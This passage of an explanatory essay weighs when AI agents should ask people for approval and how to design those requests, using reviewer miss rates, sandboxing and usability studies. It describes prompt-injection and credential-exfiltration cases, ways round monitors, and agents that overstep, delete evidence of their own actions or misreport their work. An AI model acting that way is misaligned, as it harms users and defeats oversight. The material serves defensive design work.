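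| Average loss prevented | $0.005 | $2.50 |
| Average cost of asking | $0.16 | $0.92 |

Asking a person about the file read costs about 33 times what it saves, while asking about the transfer is clearly worthwhile. A file read causes little loss because it doesn't send the file anywhere. If the agent can also send mail, it is better to ask when it tries to send something.

The hardest value to estimate is q, so it helps to calculate how high it must be for asking a person to be worthwhile. With the other values fixed, the threshold is about one malicious action in 2,700 for transfers and about one in 300 for file reads. The value of q can also change. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that prompt injections succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in roughly 0.1% of single attempts, but in 5% to 6% of cases when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts.

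The transfer prompt needs a catch rate of at least 18% to pay for itself. Anthropic's paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, and at that rate the prompt would cost 92 cents but prevent only 68 cents of loss. The developer would then have to improve the prompt or find some other protection, because the transfer still wouldn't be safe to allow unchecked.

### What one prompt costs the others

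The rule so far treats the catch rate, r, as fixed, but r can fall as people get more prompts, as it seems to have done among Anthropic's testers.

Suppose the user in the example approves five transfers a day, and the developer adds 50 prompts about file reads. If the extra prompts lower the catch rate on transfers from 50% to 40%, each transfer prompt prevents $2.00 of loss instead of $2.50. Over five transfers that is $2.50 a day, or five cents for each file prompt. The true cost of asking about a file read is then about 21 cents rather than 16. (People who approve more readily also refuse fewer harmless transfers, which gives a little of this back.)

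A fuller rule adds this damage to the right-hand side by summing q × L × the drop in r over all the other prompts. A prompt that saves 20 cents and costs 18 is not worth showing once the five cents of damage raises its total cost to 23 cents.

The rule also compares only two options, asking a person and letting the action run unchecked, but developers have others. Several of these need no human attention, so it makes sense to try them first and ask a person only about any actions these don't resolve.

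### Making the action impossible

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task needs. An agent that can read a database but not write to it can't delete the records, even if the user or an attacker tells it to, or if it tries to by mistake.

Isolation does the same for a whole workspace. When Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code, permission prompts fell by 84%. Inside the sandbox, the agent could read files and write to its workspace without asking, but it couldn't reach the network by default. A sandbox needs to limit both file and network access. Anthropic explains that a hijacked agent with unrestricted network access could send out the user's secret keys, and one with unrestricted file access could escape the sandbox and gain network access.

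Isolation matters most when the user can't judge the request. Claude Code's users are mostly programmers, who can read a command, but most users of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, can't. Anthropic concluded that they shouldn't have to decide whether a shell command is safe. In the rule's terms, their r would be close to zero. Cowork therefore runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can access only the folders the user has chosen. Passwords and keys stay outside the virtual machine. The user can make a folder read-only, or allow changes but not deletions.

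Hard limits also work when the user has been fooled. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher sent an employee an ordinary-looking email that asked them to run a ready-made prompt in Claude Code. The prompt's setup steps included an instruction to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. A reviewer that compares actions with the user's instructions would have found no conflict, because the user had supplied the instructions. Anthropic concludes that only limits on outgoing connections and on access to the credentials would have stopped the attack.

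These limits fail when the attack uses something they permit. Cowork had to contact Anthropic's servers, so its filter allowed that traffic. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file with hidden instructions and an attacker's account key could get the agent to upload the user's files to the attacker's account on those servers. Anthropic now checks whose key a request carries as well as where it is going. Anthropic also warns that any sandbox with network access can leak whatever the agent can read.

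The invoice leak would also get past a filter on addresses. A developer could stop it by splitting the job so that the agent with access to the raw rows can't send mail and can pass on only totals, in a format with no room for anything else. But someone has to foresee the problem and build that format, and the split would also block the auditor's legitimate request for the rows.

A limit can also take effect too late. Claude Code used to read a project's settings before it asked whether the user trusted the folder. An attacker could put a command in those settings that would run on the user's computer before the question appeared. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer.

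Isolation also makes an agent less useful and harder to monitor. Each new task may require somebody to give the sandboxed agent more access. Companies evaluating Cowork found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic lets them retrieve event logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

### Making it reversible, or making it wait

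If a harmful action can't be ruled out, the next best thing is to be able to undo it. This lowers L even if nobody recognises the attack beforehand. Anthropic applies this reasoning to edits inside a programmer's project. Claude Code's auto mode allows them without review because version control, the software that keeps earlier versions of each file, lets the user inspect the edits later and restore what was there.

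A delay does something similar for actions that become final. A mail program could hold a message for ten minutes, and a bank could hold a transfer overnight and notify the account holder. Suppose the overnight hold lets the user cancel 60% of the bad transfers that get past the prompt. The average loss from such a transfer then falls from $5,000 to $2,000, and the prompt prevents $1.00 of loss instead of $2.50, barely more than the 92 cents it costs. If the hold let users cancel slightly more of these transfers, the prompt would cost more than it saves, and the developer could drop it.

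A delay helps only if someone checks the action during it. One of the compromised agents in Li and colleagues' experiment deleted the messages that would have exposed it, so notice of the action has to reach the user through a channel the agent doesn't control. Backups and other means of recovery also have to be somewhere the agent can't delete them, as Grigorev found when one command deleted his backups along with his database.

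Delay is also most disruptive when the work is urgent. Neither delay nor undo helps once stolen data has left, so a person can stop a file from reaching an outsider only during the ten minutes before it is sent.

### Letting a model review it

Automatic review doesn't tire and requires almost no effort from the user. Trębacz and colleagues report that, of the 720 actions in their snapshot of OpenAI's coding agent Codex that would have interrupted somebody, the reviewing model approved 713 and refused seven. In four of those seven cases the agent found a safer way to continue, so only three questions reached a person. OpenAI still sends some decisions to the user by design, such as requests for access to apps when Codex operates a computer.

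In Anthropic's tests, the reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode blocked only 0.4% of ordinary tool calls, but it missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data and 17% of 52 real cases of overreach. Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number". It is based on about nine misses, so the true miss rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic says that auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure", and that switching to it might be a step backwards for somebody who had been approving every action carefully.

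In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had authorised the action. In one case, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, a proposed change to shared code), and the reviewer took that as consent to overwrite the shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

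The reviewer might do better than a person on the invoice. It receives the user's messages, including "summary totals only", and all of the agent's earlier tool calls, so it would have the evidence if one of those calls copied the raw rows into report.csv. But it doesn't receive what the agent's tools return, so it could miss the problem if the rows reached the file in a less obvious way.

#### Newer results

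Anthropic has strengthened the reviewer since March. It paid Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, and then gave the reviewer more context, such as whether a code repository was public. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the improved reviewer caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic also added a category of actions the reviewer should never approve, including sending code or secrets outside. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

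In another test that Anthropic commissioned, from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode. The reviewer had little to catch, though, because attacks on the same models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without it. The Codex result is better evidence about automatic review. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with automatic review, a drop of about 70%. Some of that drop may be due to the sandbox, which full access also removes.

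The least favorable results come from an independent test. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but its limits weren't, such as which of several things to delete. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and Claude Code's auto mode let through 81.0% of the ones that overstepped. This was partly because auto mode never reviewed 93 of the 253, which were edits to files inside the project and so passed automatically. When the usual delete command wasn't available, the agent often got the same effect by editing a file that records the state of the system. Version control can restore such a file, but not whatever the system has deleted in the meantime.

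Of the 160 actions the reviewer examined, it blocked 29.7% of the bad ones and 31.9% of the good ones. That gives a d′ of about zero, meaning it couldn't tell good actions from bad on these tasks. The study dates from April 2026, before most of the improvements, and nobody seems to have repeated it.

| Test | Bad actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: ordinary tool calls | – | 0.4% |
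| Anthropic: real overreach | 17% | – |
| Anthropic: synthetic data theft | 5.7% | – |
| Anthropic: dangerous commands also shown to testers | 11% | – |
| Anthropic: Apollo's attacks, improved reviewer | 7% | – |
| Ji and colleagues: ambiguous tasks, reviewed actions only | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Trębacz and colleagues: synthetic overreach (Codex) | 9.7% | – |
| Trębacz and colleagues: synthetic prompt injection (Codex) | 0.7% | – |

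### Is the model better than a person?

The reviewer's 17% miss rate can't be compared with the 24% to 55% of malicious requests that people approved in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, or the 40% of overreach that people approved in Yan's, because miss rates depend too much on the test. In the table, one reviewer's miss rate ranges from about 6% to 70% across tests. Ji and colleagues say their result reflects a different workload and doesn't contradict Anthropic's.

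A miss rate depends on both the reviewer and the set of actions. Hossain's volunteers mostly faced disguised requests, while Yan's participants judged mildly helpful extras. Anthropic collected its 52 cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes actions that everybody overlooked. A person's catch rate on this set would look better than it should, and nobody knows how the reviewer would do on the missing actions.

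Only a test of people and the reviewer on the same actions can settle which does better, and Anthropic's experiment with paid testers comes closest to that. It is good evidence that the reviewer catches more of the blatant commands in a coding session than people do, but it can't show which would do better on the invoice.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and the flagging may have worked differently in the two groups, so the gap only mildly supports auto mode.

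Adding a person after the reviewer helps little, since Anthropic's testers caught only about 5% of the commands that the reviewer had let through. If a reviewer caught 89% of the malicious transfers in the earlier example and the user caught 5% of the rest, asking about every transfer the reviewer had passed would prevent about three cents of loss per prompt but cost 92 cents. A person is more useful when the reviewer flags an action as dangerous but can't determine whether the user wants it. In one case inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public site. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do next, which only the user could decide.

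Copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, more so than different people do, so an attacker can practise on their own copy of an automatic reviewer until something works and then use it on everybody. Trębacz and colleagues found in their own testing that people and programs could mislead the Codex reviewer into approving commands, and they say explicitly that the reviewer guarantees nothing.

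### Agreeing a plan first

Asking a person to approve a plan moves their decision to the start of the task, when they are thinking about what they want. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based supervision in Chen and colleagues' experiment, and Claude Code's users are far more likely to reject a plan than a single action. One plan can also replace dozens of prompts, which helps people keep catching malicious actions in the prompts that remain.

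Planning takes work, though. The 17 experienced developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* described going back and forth with the agent over structure and wording, and splitting jobs into pieces small enough to check. One said writing a coherent prompt was "like writing a story". The developers couldn't always tell beforehand how much detail the agent needed.

When reviewing the finished work, several then assumed the agent had followed the plan, and they judged the output by how good the plan looked. They rarely watched the agent while it worked. This would help an attacker, because hijacking the agent doesn't change how good the plan looks.

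Software can enforce some parts of a plan, such as a list of permitted recipients or a spending limit, and stop to ask the user when the agent departs from them. A phrase like "send the auditor a summary" is much harder to enforce. Standing rules written by users have a related problem, since the people in Yan's experiment who wrote them let more overreach through.

### How often to ask

Some actions will still need a person's approval. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) worked out when an agent should stop for confirmation during a long task to finish it correctly in the least time. They first watched eight people supervise real agents. When the result looked wrong, people typically went back to the beginning, checked the steps until they found the mistake, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid everything from that step.

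Their model compares the time spent on checks with the time lost to mistakes that go unnoticed. A check takes a few seconds whether or not anything is wrong. Without it, a mistake may spread to later steps, which gives the person more steps to search and the agent more to redo. The chance that a series of steps is all correct is the product of each step's probability of success. At 90% per step, ten steps all succeed about 35% of the time. The model works backwards from the end of the task and, for each point, finds the next check that gives the lowest expected total time. It places checks closer together when steps are less reliable or repairs take longer.

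In the test, 48 people supervised a simulated agent that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game, in tasks of eight to 16 steps. Tasks took 13.54% less time when people checked at the times the model chose than when they checked only at the end (229 seconds on average, compared with 265). Each check was also about 38% quicker, because people had to look only at the most recent steps. Thirty-nine participants (81%) preferred the intermediate checks.

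How much time intermediate checks saved depended almost entirely on when the agent made its mistake. The checks cut the time by about 29% when the mistake came early and by about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. So a good time to ask the person is soon after the start, before the agent has done much work based on a misunderstanding.

The schedule is a poor guide for malicious actions. The model counts only time and assumes that every mistake can be fixed by redoing steps, but an email sent to an outsider can't be taken back. An attack is also likely to do its damage late, once the agent has gathered something worth stealing, and late in a task the extra checks took more time than they saved. The model also assumes that a person who checks will find the mistake, which sets r at 100%. Even in the preliminary study, people failed to identify an error in five of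 40 trials. Participants in the main experiment met an error in six of every seven tasks, so they had good reason to look for one.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge much of this and suggest that future systems might always stop before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent seems. A developer could combine the two ideas by timing ordinary checks to save work and requiring others based on how much harm the action would do if it were malicious.

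### A second person

For the largest risks, a developer can require two people to approve. The second approval adds another interruption and some more false refusals, which together cost about 87 cents in the transfer example. The expected loss from malicious transfers that the first person misses is $2.50 per transfer, so the second person has to catch at least 35% of them to justify that cost. For a $50,000 transfer, catching about 3.5% would be enough.

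If the two people's mistakes were unrelated, the second would catch half of the malicious transfers the first missed, and the check would be worth its cost even for a $5,000 transfer. But the transfers the first person missed are harder than average to recognise, and both people may be looking at the same misleading screen, as Bybit's three signers were. The second approver should therefore work from different information, for example by ringing the recipient on a known number or opening the file instead of reading its name. A second person also tends to know less about what the user wanted, and each may assume that the other has checked.

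### Who answers for the click

Wang and colleagues point out that only users know their own intent. This is one argument for still asking people to approve some actions, even though they do badly in these tests. Most of the misses by Anthropic's reviewer were mistakes about what the user had agreed to, which supports this argument.

The other argument is responsibility. When an agent pays the wrong supplier or leaks a customer's records, the people harmed want someone who had the authority to stop it to answer for it. Employees have a reason to look carefully because they know their employer can discipline them and a court can hold them liable, neither of which is possible with a reviewing model.

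Asking a user to approve an action can shift blame to them without protecting them. If r is close to zero, so is the left side of the rule, regardless of who approves the action. The developer who adds the prompt isn't the one interrupted, and gets a record that the user agreed. Something similar happened to Grigorev and Bybit's chief executive. Both publicly blamed themselves for skipping checks, although the chief executive would probably have learned little from his.

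Holding users responsible makes sense for decisions they can make well, such as how much access to give an agent, whether a plan is right or whether to spend the money. When most users misjudge a tool call, responsibility belongs more naturally with whoever designed the approval prompt and could have measured how often it works.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output, stop it, and "remain aware" of automation bias. When a remote biometric system, such as face recognition, identifies someone, two competent people must confirm the identification before anybody acts on it. There are exceptions for policing and border control where the law considers this requirement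 disproportionate.

The duty doesn't apply yet, because an amendment postponed its start from 2 August 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas, including certain uses in employment, education and law enforcement, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the delay covers the part of the Act that contains Article 14. High-risk systems would probably include an agent that ranks job applicants but not one that reconciles invoices.

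Being aware of automation bias is a weak safeguard, since the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey who knew most about the risks were more likely to approve actions without a close look. The effect of oversight requirements will depend heavily on how regulators check compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether the oversight works. If people caught 5% of malicious requests at an approval prompt, the prompt could still pass a checklist that covers whether a person can refuse, but it would fail a test with planted requests.

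## Designing the request so that a bad one can be recognised

In the invoice example, a bare "Send report.csv?" gives the user a file name and two buttons. A better request would put the contents of the file next to the restriction the user typed. Hossain and colleagues built their linked summary on four principles: repeat what the user asked for, show the exact action, state what it adds up to with the earlier steps, and let the user check every claim. With some invented details, the invoice request might then look like this:

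| Part of the request | What the user sees |
|---|---|
| Your instruction | "Reconcile the supplier invoices and send the auditor summary totals only." |
| Action | Email report.csv to the external auditor, at the address in your contacts |
| Effect | The auditor will receive 412 separate invoice rows. The file contains no totals. |
| Evidence | Step 4: the agent read a vendor's note. Step 5: the agent copied 412 rows into report.csv. (Links open the file and both steps.) |
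| Buttons | Don't send / Send this file once / Stop the agent |

The first and third lines contradict each other, and a user can see that without knowing what prompt injection is.

### The user's own words

The request should quote the user's instruction exactly, because a paraphrase can drop a limiting word such as "only". The user may have typed the instruction an hour earlier and now be thinking about something else.

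The best evidence that an approver needs to see the user's instruction comes from software. When Hossain and colleagues stopped their monitoring program from comparing actions with the instruction, it detected 30 of 80 cumulative violations instead of 69, and its false alarms rose from 5 to 15 in 120 harmless cases. A person who can't see the instruction has the same difficulty, because raw invoice rows, for example, aren't wrong in themselves. The experiment with volunteers can't isolate the effect of showing the restriction, because the screens that showed it also showed the agent's history.

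A long task may involve thirty instructions, and users won't read an approval prompt that repeats them all. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) recommends showing selected cues that suit the task and the person, but the selection can leave out the instruction that matters. Explicit limits ("only", "never", "don't share") should probably always appear, along with any later message that changes them, such as one the user sent after the auditor rang, telling the agent to send the rows after all.

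### The exact action

The prompt should show the tool, file and recipient that the software will use. The approval should be tied to those details, because otherwise the software could execute a different action from the one the person approved. It should cover the file's contents as well as its name, work only once, and lapse if anything changes. In Hossain and colleagues' design, the software checks an action again if its details change after the review.

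An "always allow" button next to "send" undermines this because it turns the user's judgement of one file into a standing rule about files that don't exist yet. If a product offers lasting permission, it should ask for it separately.

Exact details are also useless if nobody can read them, as Bybit's signers found with their strings of code. A prompt can show a readable name with the full address beneath it, as long as the software looks up the name itself instead of taking it from the agent.

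### What the earlier steps add up to

The request should state the result of the action in one sentence, so that the user doesn't have to work it out from a log. That sentence depends on a good record of the earlier steps. Without such a record, Hossain and colleagues' program detected only 16 of the 80 cumulative violations. With a record but no links showing which file came from which, it detected 48.

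The paper's wording describes the attachment as built from raw invoice rows, but that is also true of a proper summary, whose totals are calculated from those rows. The paper's program deliberately lets a file inherit the history of everything that went into it, even material that no longer appears in the file. A user who saw much the same sentence on every legitimate summary would soon learn to ignore it. The phrase "412 separate invoice rows" works better because it describes only the bad file.

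To describe an attachment's contents in the approval prompt, the software has to look inside the file. It can easily count the rows in a spreadsheet, but it will have trouble reading a scanned contract. When it can't check the contents, it should display a notice in the prompt that they weren't checked.

Hossain and colleagues did not include a statement in the prompt that the action breaks the rule, partly because their experiment compared two screens with identical facts. A product could add "This may conflict with 'summary totals only'", which would help a hurried user. But people may then treat a prompt without such a line as safe, and the program missed some violations.

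For violations that pass through several files, they suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation. But a diagram may not be an improvement. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* tested three ways of summarising an agent's work with 12 participants. They recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% with a checklist of what the task required and what the agent had assumed. Each design was used with different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap. But several participants accepted wrong answers because the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart shows the process first.

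### Evidence from a record the agent can't edit

A hijacked agent's account of its own actions is unreliable. If the vendor's note has led it to copy the raw rows, it may describe the file as "the summary you asked for". Hossain and colleagues' recorder therefore captures the agent's calls and their effects and never reads the agent's description of them, so an attacker who controls the agent's text still can't change the record.

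Honest agents also make mistakes. In another study from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, an agent ordering food reported that it had put three items in the basket. The participant believed the report, but the basket held only two.

Training could make the agent's account even less reliable. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi point out that developers may treat people's approvals as a sign of good work when training the next model. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, the model learns to write smooth requests. They present this as a risk and don't show that it has happened, but it is a good reason not to let the agent write its own approval prompts.

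A trusted record can still be incomplete. When Hossain and colleagues removed part of their record, the program detected 51 of the 80 cumulative violations instead of 69. The prompt should show such a gap plainly ("No record of how this file was made"), because a blank space looks like a sign that nothing is wrong.

Each claim in an approval request should link to the agent's step that supports it, but the fact most important to the decision should appear on the approval screen itself. In the Microsoft researchers' studies, some participants never opened all the screenshots offered as evidence, and participants often believed they had checked thoroughly when they had missed something.

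### The buttons

Google's redesign of a Chrome warning shows how much the buttons alone can affect people's choices. In the summer of 2014, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues tested new versions of the page that appears when the browser can't confirm a site's identity (*Improving SSL Warnings*). The new text was shorter and free of jargon. The new design made the safe choice a bright blue button and hid the option to continue to the site behind a link marked "Advanced".

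| Version | People who stayed away from the site |
|---|---|
| Old text, old design | 30.9% |
| New text, old design | 32.1% |
| New text, new design, grey background | 58.3% |
| New text, new design, yellow background | 53.3% |

Each figure comes from more than 4,000 warnings. Better writing raised the share of people who stayed away by about one percentage point, and better buttons raised it by another 26. After Google released the grey version to everyone, the share rose from 37% to 62%, and about four months later it was still 61%, so novelty can't explain the whole gain. But most Chrome users saw this warning once a month or less, which makes the result weak evidence of how someone who answers prompts all day would behave.

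People followed the new warning without understanding it much better. In a separate survey, 49% correctly answered that ignoring it might let a hacker read their email, up from 38% with the old text. The only other option was malware, so guessing would have scored about 50%. Felt and colleagues also couldn't tell which warnings came from real attacks and which were false alarms, so the new buttons may have made people refuse more often without helping them tell the difference.

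Copying this design onto every approval prompt would be a mistake. If it raised refusals of harmless requests by the same 27 percentage points, a user with 200 prompts a day would wrongly refuse about 55 more of them. Routine prompts should give both choices equal weight. The bright "Don't send" button makes sense when the software has found a possible conflict or can't trace the file.

An approval request may also need more options than accept and reject. In the first Microsoft study, four of the 12 participants wanted to suggest an alternative to the agent's proposal. In the invoice case, a "Send totals instead" button would be convenient if the agent had merely been careless. But if an attacker has redirected the agent, that button returns the task to an agent that is following the attacker's instructions, so the user also needs a way to stop it and see what it read.

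### Making people read the line that matters

Clear wording doesn't help people who don't read it. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013), in *Your Attention Please*, tested ways to force people to look. They paid online workers to review games on three websites. The third site secretly belonged to the researchers, and 2,277 people saw a request to install software there. About half saw the publisher listed as "Microsoft Corporation", and the rest saw "Miicr0s0ft Corporation".

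In a separate experiment, 872 people dismissed the same box as many times as they could in five minutes. Halfway through, a previously irrelevant line of text changed to an instruction to press "No" and finish early. The last column shows how many did so the first time the instruction appeared.

| Version of the box | Installed from the fake publisher | Installed from the real publisher | Noticed the changed line at once |
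|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 61% | 63% | 14% |
| Key line in yellow on black | 39% | 65% | 15% |
| Key line highlighted, with a five-second wait | 31% | 60% | 59% |
| User has to retype the key line | 32% | 60% | 73% |

With the ordinary box, people treated the real and fake publishers almost identically, with a d′ of about 0.07. Retyping raised d′ to about 0.70. That is still poor, but it means people got better at telling the two apart, which the Chrome study couldn't show. The yellow text worked nearly as well on people who saw the box once, but hardly at all on people who had dismissed it many times.

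Retyping a name gets people to look at it, but doesn't make them suspicious. Of the 31 people who retyped the fake name and installed the software anyway, 23 could pick out the misspelled version from a list afterwards. In pilot tests, people who had noticed the odd spelling often said their antivirus software would protect them.

Retyping deterred more people from approving harmless requests in a smaller experiment, where a game asked for access to the computer. It cut the share who let the game read all their files from 51% to 7%, but it also cut approvals of a harmless request from 57% to 23%. Only about 30 people saw each retyping version. Doubling a five-second wait to ten seconds seemed to put people off both kinds of request about equally.

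In *Harder to Ignore?*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues reran the repetition test and added people who had seen the box only a few times. With the ordinary box, heavy repetition cut the share who responded to the change to about a third. It had no such effect with the two features that forced people to interact with the line itself. This is encouraging, but people may have looked harder for a way out of a tedious task than they would for an attack.

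Changing the look of a warning is the approach that has been tested the longest. In the app store experiment, warning screens that changed still had a 21-point advantage after three weeks. Vance and colleagues varied the screens with a warning symbol, a red background, a jiggle and a zoom, which had held people's attention best in earlier brain scans. However, a person who looks at a box because it jiggles may still read the wrong line.

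Choosing which line to emphasise is harder in an agent's request than it was in an installation box. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues picked a box in which only the publisher's name could reveal the trick. In the invoice request, the line to emphasise is the one about the 412 rows, and making the user retype the auditor's address would draw their attention to a detail that is correct. In another attack, the line to emphasise would be the recipient. Software has to find the conflict before it can emphasise the right line, so these features depend on the same record as the sentence about the effect.

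### When a clearer display only adds confidence

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* tested an improved display that listed a task's requirements, marked each as met, unmet or unknown, and linked each to the relevant screenshot. Each of 12 people judged four of an agent's answers with this display and four with an ordinary record of the agent's steps. The improved display raised people's confidence more than their accuracy, so the fact that users like a redesigned prompt doesn't show that it helps them judge more accurately.

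With the new display, people took an average of 230 seconds when they correctly spotted a wrong answer, compared with 271 with the old one. They judged 37 of 48 answers correctly, up from 35, but when they accepted a wrong answer, they rated their confidence at 4.8 out of 7, up from 3.6. The study had 12 participants, so these estimates are very uncertain, and it can't rule out a useful improvement in accuracy.

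Much of the false confidence may come from how the researchers filled in the display. They followed the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the screen showed a green tick. A clear layout seems to make people believe what it shows, which helps only if the information is true. The invoice prompt should therefore state facts the user can compare ("412 separate rows") and leave out green ticks.

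### Asking people to think first

Another approach is to interrupt the habit of accepting with a step that makes people reason before they decide, which psychologists call a cognitive forcing function. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three of these on 199 people who chose healthier ingredients for meals with advice from an AI system. Some people had to make their own choice before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Each design was meant to give people a chance to think for themselves before they saw the advice.

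People followed wrong advice less often under these conditions than when the system gave its advice with an explanation, but they gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so it may be smallest for the people who most need help.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi apply this idea to agents. They propose that users record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, which would also leave a record for later review. At high-stakes moments, users would answer a question such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" Their article presents an argument and possible remedies, but they didn't test whether such questions help people refuse malicious actions.

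The invoice case suggests that asking users what they expect before showing them the request should work better than asking for a reason afterwards, because they answer before seeing how the agent frames it. A user who first has to write down what the auditor should receive will probably write "the totals", and may then notice that the file has none. A user who has to justify approving a request that already looks fine will more likely write "auditor needs it" and carry on.

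Much of the benefit may be available without asking the user to type anything more. The user already recorded a view, "summary totals only", before the agent proposed anything. Quoting it above the action gives the user something of their own to compare the request with.

### How much friction people will accept

People can escape an irritating prompt by turning it off, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions already start that way. Suppose a redesign raises the catch rate from r₁ to r₂ but drives a share s of users to switch prompts off, after which they catch nothing. The redesign catches more attacks overall only if

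s < 1 − r₁/r₂

Redesigning the request so that users recognise 60% of bad ones instead of 40% is worthwhile if fewer than a third of users switch the prompts off as a result. If recognition rises only to 45%, losing one user in nine cancels the gain. The loss of protection is likely to be greater than these figures imply, because the users who get the most prompts have the most reason to switch them off and are also the most exposed to attack.

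Small delays add up in the same way. One of Bravo-Lillo and colleagues' features made people drag the pointer across the key line before they could proceed, which took three or four seconds with practice. That adds 10 to 13 minutes a day for someone who answers 200 prompts, but at most 20 seconds for five bank transfers.

Developers should therefore force people to read a request only when the action could do serious damage or the software can't explain it. Ordinary requests need the clear sentence and two plain buttons. A developer who adds more should measure, before and after the change, how many people turn the prompts off and what share of bad requests the others catch.
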